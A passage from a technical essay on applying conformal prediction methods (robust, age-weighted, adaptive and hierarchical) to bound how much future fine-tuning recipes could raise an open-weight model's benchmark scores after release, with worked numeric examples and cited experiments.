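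| New test set | Target coverage | Average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2,000 new images) | 95% | 88% |
| ImageNet (10,000 new images) | 90% | 80% |

The robust sets covered more of the new images with every method of estimating the radius, and they were not much larger. This is encouraging because the estimates assume a structure that the real shift probably didn't have.

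On both test sets, the miss rate of ordinary conformal prediction at least doubled, from 5% to 12% and from 10% to 20%. A shift that does this must have a total variation distance of at least α, so the total variation rule would have returned every possible label. The chi-square ball used in the tests allows a smaller margin. A radius of 0.11 is enough to include a fall in coverage from 90% to 80%, and a threshold at the 96.3rd percentile keeps coverage at 90% for every shift within that radius. Chi-square divergence grows quickly when a shift concentrates probability in a thin tail, so a ball just large enough to include a given loss of ordinary coverage excludes the shifts that would most reduce coverage at a higher threshold. The developer has to believe that real shifts obey this restriction too.

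The radius doesn't always have to be exact. In another experiment on nine regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the chi-square radius at 0.01 and shifted the test data by various amounts. On five of the datasets, ordinary intervals covered less than the 95% target, and the robust ones raised average coverage above it. For one of those five, the measured divergence was 3.65, far larger than the radius. Robust intervals are built for the worst shift of a given size, and many real shifts are less harmful.

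But an estimate based on past variation can't account for a change larger than any in the past. Suppose α is 0.1 and the method considers only groups with at least a third of the cases. If no more than 3.3% of all cases exceed the threshold, then no such group can have more than 10% of its cases above it. The method therefore never needs a threshold above the 96.7th percentile, which corresponds to a total variation radius of 0.067. The estimated radius would be at most 0.067 even for a developer about to use reinforcement learning for the first time, because it reflects only the differences among supervised recipes.

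A better estimate requires data from the future distribution. Ai and Ren suggest using a small labelled sample from the target population if one exists. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) apply robust conformal prediction to vehicles that must avoid moving obstacles. They say that the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge, and they estimate it from a few recorded runs in the new conditions. For conditions with no recorded runs, they pool the data from the most similar conditions they have seen.

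In a simulator with ten environments, Rahaman and colleagues trained on every second one and tested on all ten. The robust regions kept their 90% coverage throughout. But most of the unseen environments lay between two training environments. A new class of recipe may not lie between past classes, and the most similar past class may not be similar enough. Pooling last year's distillation runs is reasonable for distillation from a slightly better teacher. But a developer in 2024 that pooled the closest supervised recipes to estimate the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning would have predicted little of that effect.

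### Past changes of class as the evidence

The most relevant evidence is how much residuals rose when earlier classes of recipe arrived. Suppose the developer has records of four such changes and measures, for each, how far the new class raised residuals above those of the classes already in use, taking the largest rise if models differ. In the invented example, the four rises are 3, 5, 6 and 8 points. Setting ε to 8 then means assuming that the next rise will be no larger than the largest so far.

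This bases the margin on data, but changes of class now have to be exchangeable. The earlier count for recipes then guarantees only a 4/5, or 80%, probability that the fifth lift stays within the record of 8 points. No method that relies on exchangeability alone can get a higher guarantee from four lifts.

The risk of a larger lift adds to the 10% miss rate that the bound already allows. The bound of 65, with recipes as the units, therefore has guaranteed coverage of only about 70%. To guarantee 90% coverage overall, the developer could allow 5% for the lift and 5% for the residuals. That would require records of 19 changes of class as well as 19 recipes, and few developers will have seen 19 classes of fine-tuning recipe.

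The developer could instead assume that lifts follow a bell curve. Four lifts of 3, 5, 6 and 8 points would then give a 95% upper limit of 11 points for the next lift, which would raise the bound from 65 to 68. But four lifts are too few to test that assumption.

Even 80% may be too optimistic. The number of changes depends on how the developer defines a class. A developer that counts every variant of supervised fine-tuning as a new class will record many small lifts and underestimate a change like the arrival of reinforcement learning. The lifts may also grow over time, as teachers get stronger and people spend more compute on fine-tuning. The rise of the mathematics bound from 3% to 94%, described earlier, is consistent with such growth, although better pretraining may explain part of it.

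When no labelled sample from the future is available, Ai and Ren suggest computing the result for a range of radii and letting users choose. With ten recipes, a release document could state in a few lines that the 90% bound is 57 if the next recipe resembles the old ones, 65 if it lifts every model by up to 8 points, and one point higher for each further point of lift. A reader who expects the next class of recipe to add 30 points would use a bound of 87, and could discuss that expectation with the developer without having to dispute the statistics.

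## Discounting old recipes and updating the bound after release

The bounds of 57 and 65 give a recipe from several years ago as much influence as one from last month. If recipes change gradually, the recent ones are a better guide to the next. A developer can discount the older residuals before release, then keep correcting its bounds as new results come in.

### Weights that depend only on age

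*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose the weights. Each past recipe i gets a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which is higher if the developer trusts that recipe more as a guide, and the new recipe gets a weight of 1. The threshold is the same weighted percentile as in the method with likelihood ratios, with a mass of 1/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) at infinity. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights don't require a forecast of the future mix.

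They can cost coverage, however. Take the list of all n + 1 residuals, including the new one, and let the new residual trade places with the i-th old one. Write dᵢ for the total variation distance between the distributions of the list before and after this swap. Then

P(Y ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

In outline, at most a share α of the total weight lies above the weighted threshold, so a residual drawn from the list in proportion to the weights exceeds it with probability at most α. The developer needs a bound for the new residual rather than a random draw. Swapping the new residual with the i-th one changes the probability of a miss by at most dᵢ, and the weighted average of these changes is the loss in the formula.

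If recipes are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full 1 − α coverage holds for any fixed weights. Discounting old recipes unnecessarily can therefore loosen the bound, but it does not break the guarantee. With likelihood-ratio weights, the guarantee may not hold if the shift they correct for has not happened.

For independent recipes, Barber and colleagues show that dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two swapped residuals. The limit is nearly twice d because the swap moves two residuals. Because these distances depend only on the residuals, a predictor that already accounts for rising compute can reduce them.

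The developer must fix the weights without looking at the residuals. Barber and colleagues expect a rough idea of the drift to be enough for choosing weights in practice. On Australian electricity data, their method kept coverage near 90% during a long period when coverage from ordinary conformal prediction fell far below that. But the developer needs numbers for the distances to state a guarantee, and ten recipes are too few to estimate them well.

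### How much discounting ten recipes allow

Each of the ten recipes contributes one number, the largest residual among its 20 models. If the newest three recipes each have a swap distance of 0.1 and the other seven, which are much older, each have a distance of 0.8, the coverage loss with equal weights can be as high as (3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.8)/11, or 0.54. A nominal 90% bound then has guaranteed coverage of only 36%.

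Reducing the weight of each of the seven old recipes to 0.1 cuts the possible coverage loss to 0.86/4.7, or 0.18. But the weights, including the new recipe's, now add up to only 4.7, so 1/4.7, or 21%, of the mass lies at infinity and the 90% bound is trivial. The developer could still state an informative bound at a lower nominal level. The last column of the table shows the highest coverage such a bound can guarantee after subtracting the loss.

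| Weight of the newest three | Weight of the other seven | Possible loss of coverage | Mass at infinity | Highest guarantee for an informative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54 points | 9% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 18 points | 21% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 7.5 points | 25% | 67.5% |

No choice of weights beats the last row, which discards the old recipes. Three recent recipes can't support a 90% bound even if they are exchangeable with the next one, and no number of recipes could if each had a distance of 0.1. The developer would need 18 recipes if each had a distance of 0.05, and 45 if each had a distance of 0.08.

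Barber and colleagues suggest a smoother scheme for gradual drift, which multiplies the weight by a constant factor ρ for each step back in time. With ten recipes, a 90% bound is informative only if ρ is at least about 0.981, and at that value the oldest recipe still has 84% of the newest one's weight. Thirteen recipes would allow a ρ of 0.95. However many recipes there are, ρ must exceed 0.9, or the weights add up to too little.

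Discounting old recipes does not help when the residuals of a new class of recipes all lie above the old ones. Every swap distance is then 1, so any nonzero weight on an old recipe causes a coverage loss, and setting all the weights to zero gives only the trivial bound.

### Adjusting the bound after each miss

A developer that releases many models can also learn from its own misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target miss rate α fixed but let the level used to compute the bound vary. For release t, the developer uses the (1 − αₜ) percentile of the residuals. When the outcome is known, it sets

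αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the score exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level and so raises the next bound, while a success lets the next bound fall slightly. If the level drops to zero or below, the bound is trivial.

The resulting limit on misses requires no assumption about the data. A miss can happen only while the level is positive, and it lowers the level by less than γ, so the level never falls below −γ. Adding up all the updates from a starting level of α shows that the level after τ releases is α + γ(ατ − number of misses). Combining the two facts gives the one-sided limit that Fang derives from this argument:

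share of misses in the first τ releases ≤ α + (α + γ)/(γτ).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the excess over the target is 3/τ. The formula therefore permits 40% misses after 10 releases and 13% after 100. A larger step brings the limit down sooner but makes the bound more erratic:

| Step size γ | Limit after 10 releases | Limit after 100 releases | Level after one miss, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
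| 0.005 | none (above 100%) | 31% | 0.0955 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 13% | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 11% | −0.35 (trivial bound) |

With the largest step, a single miss leads to eight trivial bounds in a row. With the smallest step, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the limit reaches 11% only after 2,100 releases.

They had enough data for that. In one test, they predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, recalibrating on the latest 1,250 trading days. They plotted four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would have if each prediction had independently had a 10% chance of missing, and the method also performed well on the other eight. By contrast, a developer that released a model every month would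 need more than eight years to reach even 100 releases.

### How the average can hide the failures

Suppose that a new class of recipe takes every future model more than 21 points above its prediction, and that the developer keeps using its 200 old residuals. With a step of 0.05, the adaptive method gives:

| Release | Level | Amount added to the prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 9 points | miss |
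| 2 | 0.055 | between 9 and 12 points | miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | between 17 and 21 points | miss |
| 4 to 11 | −0.035 to 0 | none (trivial bound) | no miss |
| 12 | 0.005 | 21 points | miss |
| 13 to 21 | −0.040 to 0 | none (trivial bound) | no miss |
| 22 | 0.005 | 21 points | miss |

The last two rows then repeat every ten releases. After 100 releases, the method has missed 12 times, within the limit of 13%, and the share of misses tends to 10% as guaranteed. But every informative bound has failed, and the method meets its target only because nine bounds in ten are trivial. Adding the new residuals to the calibration set, as Gibbs and Candès do in their experiments, would let the informative bounds adjust, but only after the first misses.

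Even without such a shift, the limit applies only to the misses that happened to occur. Bounds that each had a 30% chance of failing may, by luck, produce few misses. Fang therefore controls the average of the true miss probabilities, which nobody observes. The method adds a statistical margin to the number of misses so far, so that with high confidence the total is at least the sum of the true probabilities. It uses this total in the update instead of the number of misses, and holds back a buffer big enough to absorb a sudden failure. With a chosen confidence, the average true miss probability up to every release then stays at or below α, however the data shift.

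In Fang's simulations, the average true miss rate of ordinary conformal prediction rose to about 8%, above the 5% target. The original adaptive method also exceeded 5% at some point in almost every run, while the new method stayed below 5% in all 500 runs. The new method issued trivial sets for 16% of the first 4,000 steps and 3% of the remaining 6,000 when it used the margin that gave the tightest intervals.

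That initial stretch of trivial sets would make the method unusable for a developer. For a 10% target and 95% confidence, the first 41 bounds are trivial with the simpler Hoeffding margin, one of three that Fang compares. Some delay is unavoidable because, as explained earlier, any method with this guarantee must almost always start with nine trivial bounds.

A stricter rule would require that observed misses never exceed 10% of the releases so far. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies this kind of constraint. The first nine bounds must always be trivial, and good performance later can't make up for an early violation. The constraint makes prediction sets larger on average even when the cases are independent draws from a known distribution, because chance alone would sometimes produce too many misses. In one example, an inspector receives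 a list of possible faults for each part. Whenever the list omits the true fault, the correction uses up part of a budget that grows by one unit every ten parts, and the constraint ensures that the budget never runs out. This suits problems where someone can repair each miss, but a developer can't make a comparable repair once a model's weights are public.

For the same reason, good average coverage across releases does not guarantee that the bound holds for any particular release. In the table above, the eight trivial bounds that followed the first three misses improved the average, but those three models still exceeded their bounds.

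### Using a new recipe's first results

Once somebody has applied a new recipe to a few other base models, the developer can use those results directly. Ordinary conformal prediction on the new recipe alone needs 9 results for a 90% bound and 19 for a 95% bound. Generalized hierarchical conformal prediction, the extension by Mallick and colleagues mentioned earlier, combines a smaller number of results with the records of old recipes:

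1. Keep the old recipes that have more results than the new one has so far.
2. Pick one of these at random as a donor. Assume that the new recipe will eventually have as many results as the donor, and drop the donor from the calibration set.
3. In each remaining recipe, old or new, set aside a number of results equal to half of those available for the new recipe, rounded down. Use them to adjust the prediction to that recipe, and compute residuals on the rest.
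4. Give every recipe equal mass and share it among its residuals. The new recipe's missing results have their share placed at infinity.

The donor is needed because the new recipe's count of results so far depends on when the developer checks, so it isn't comparable with the final counts for old recipes.

In the invented example, every recipe has 20 models, and all ten old recipes can take part because the predictor comes from separate recipes. After the donor drops out, the nine remaining old recipes and the new one each have a mass of 1/10. Suppose the new recipe has 13 results. Six are used for the adjustment, which leaves 14 models in each recipe. The new recipe has no results for seven of its 14, so 7/140, or 5%, of the mass is at infinity. A 95% bound is then informative, whereas the original hierarchical method, with ten recipes, could give only the trivial bound.

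The adjustment in step 3 matters more than the smaller mass at infinity. Suppose the developer skipped it, and the new recipe's first nine results were all 30 points above prediction. The 180 remaining old residuals would still hold 90% of the mass, so the 90% threshold would be the largest old residual, at most 21 points. For the next model with a predicted score of 40, the bound would be at most 61, but the model would probably score about 70. Coverage would still be 90% on average over recipes, but the developer would have good reason to expect a miss for this recipe. A full adjustment first raises the prediction to about 70, so the margin only has to cover differences between models under the same recipe.

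Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 reference groups of 21 cases and large differences between groups. For a 90% target, the averages over 1,000 repetitions were:

| Results from the new group | Interval width without adjustment | Interval width with adjustment | Coverage with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 92.4% |
| 5 | 32.2 | 27.5 | 92.5% |
| 10 | 30.8 | 21.2 | 91.8% |
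| 15 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 91.0% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 13.6 | 89.3% |

The last coverage figure is within sampling error of 90%. The original hierarchical method can't use the new group's results, so its interval width stayed at 33.5 throughout. At a 95% target, the original method gave only infinitely long intervals, while the new method gave finite ones once it had at least 14 results.

They also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants working full-time in California, using data from 20 census areas to predict incomes in another. The original method's 90% intervals were very wide, averaging about $531,000. Adding five results from the new area reduced the width to $316,000, and adding 20 reduced it to $175,000, with 94% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction using only those 20 results gave a width of $211,000. However, the researchers drew all the areas at random from the same set of 212, so the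 new area was exchangeable with the old ones by design.

The guarantee requires three assumptions, each doubtful for fine-tuning:

- *The new recipe is exchangeable with the old ones.* A few results don't remove this condition, because most of the calibration residuals still come from old recipes.
- *The number of models tried with a recipe is unrelated to how well it works.* In practice, people apply successful recipes to more models. Mallick and his co-authors found that moderate violations need not matter much in their experiments, but the formal guarantee no longer holds.
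- *Results under one recipe are independent draws from the same distribution.* The first people to use a recipe probably choose models that suit it, so early results may overstate its effect on the next model. The same popular base models also recur under many recipes.

A full adjustment weakens the first assumption considerably. Mallick and colleagues allow the adjustment to be a constant correction for each recipe, such as its average residual on the results set aside. Any lift common to all models under a recipe then cancels out. The new recipe can be far stronger than the old ones, provided that its results vary from model to model in a way that is exchangeable with theirs. (The simpler adjustment in their experiments only partly removes a common lift.)

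This is the first method here that could give an informative guarantee for a new class with a much larger lift than its predecessors. It would still have failed in DeepSeek's early reinforcement-learning experiments, where a correction estimated on the small models would have been close to zero, far too low for the large ones. A developer about to release a large model needs first results from other large models, which are the most expensive to obtain.

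Another limit is that, before release, the bound helps only when a competitor has published results but not the recipe, or when running the recipe on a large model would cost too much. Otherwise, the developer can fine-tune its own model with the new recipe and measure the score.

### Results that arrive after the weights are public

The adaptive methods assume that the developer knows the outcome of one release before it sets the next bound. With open weights, the developer has to wait to learn the outcome. If it releases a model every quarter and counts a miss when any fine-tuned version exceeds the bound within a year, each bound can draw only on releases at least four quarters old.

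El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that such a delay splits the method into interleaved sequences. Here there would be four, one for each quarter of the year, so the bound for a spring release would be updated using only earlier spring releases. Applying the earlier limit to each sequence and adding the results multiplies the excess by four, from 3/τ to 12/τ. After 100 releases, or 25 years, the method could still have missed 22% of the time. It could miss on all of the first 12 releases, because each sequence can begin with three misses before its bound becomes trivial. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) likewise finds that a delay of up to D rounds makes some of the constants in its guarantees D times as large.

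Delay matters most when old results soon become irrelevant. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with how long past residuals remain informative. In simulations where each residual depended directly on the one before, the ratio of the two explained much of the method's performance, though it explained less under other kinds of dependence. If new recipes replace the old ones within a year, and a release takes a year to evaluate, the developer will be correcting its bounds for recipes that people have stopped using.

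The timing of the results can also bias them. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves, for one monitoring method, that late feedback leaves the guarantee intact if the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome. That condition fails for open weights, because a miss can become known within weeks, but the developer can't confirm a success until the year is over. Updating on each result as it arrives would therefore count misses too early relative to successes. Waiting the full year for every release avoids this problem but makes the delay as long as possible. Even then, a success is provisional, since somebody may invent a stronger recipe in the second year and apply it to the same weights.

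When a result shows that a bound was too low, the developer can't recall the weights, but it can delay or cancel its next release and warn others about what the published model can now do. Only results that arrive before publication can affect the decision to publish. A developer therefore has some reason to wait if a new class of recipe has just appeared and its first results on other base models are coming in, though waiting doesn't protect against a class that appears after release.
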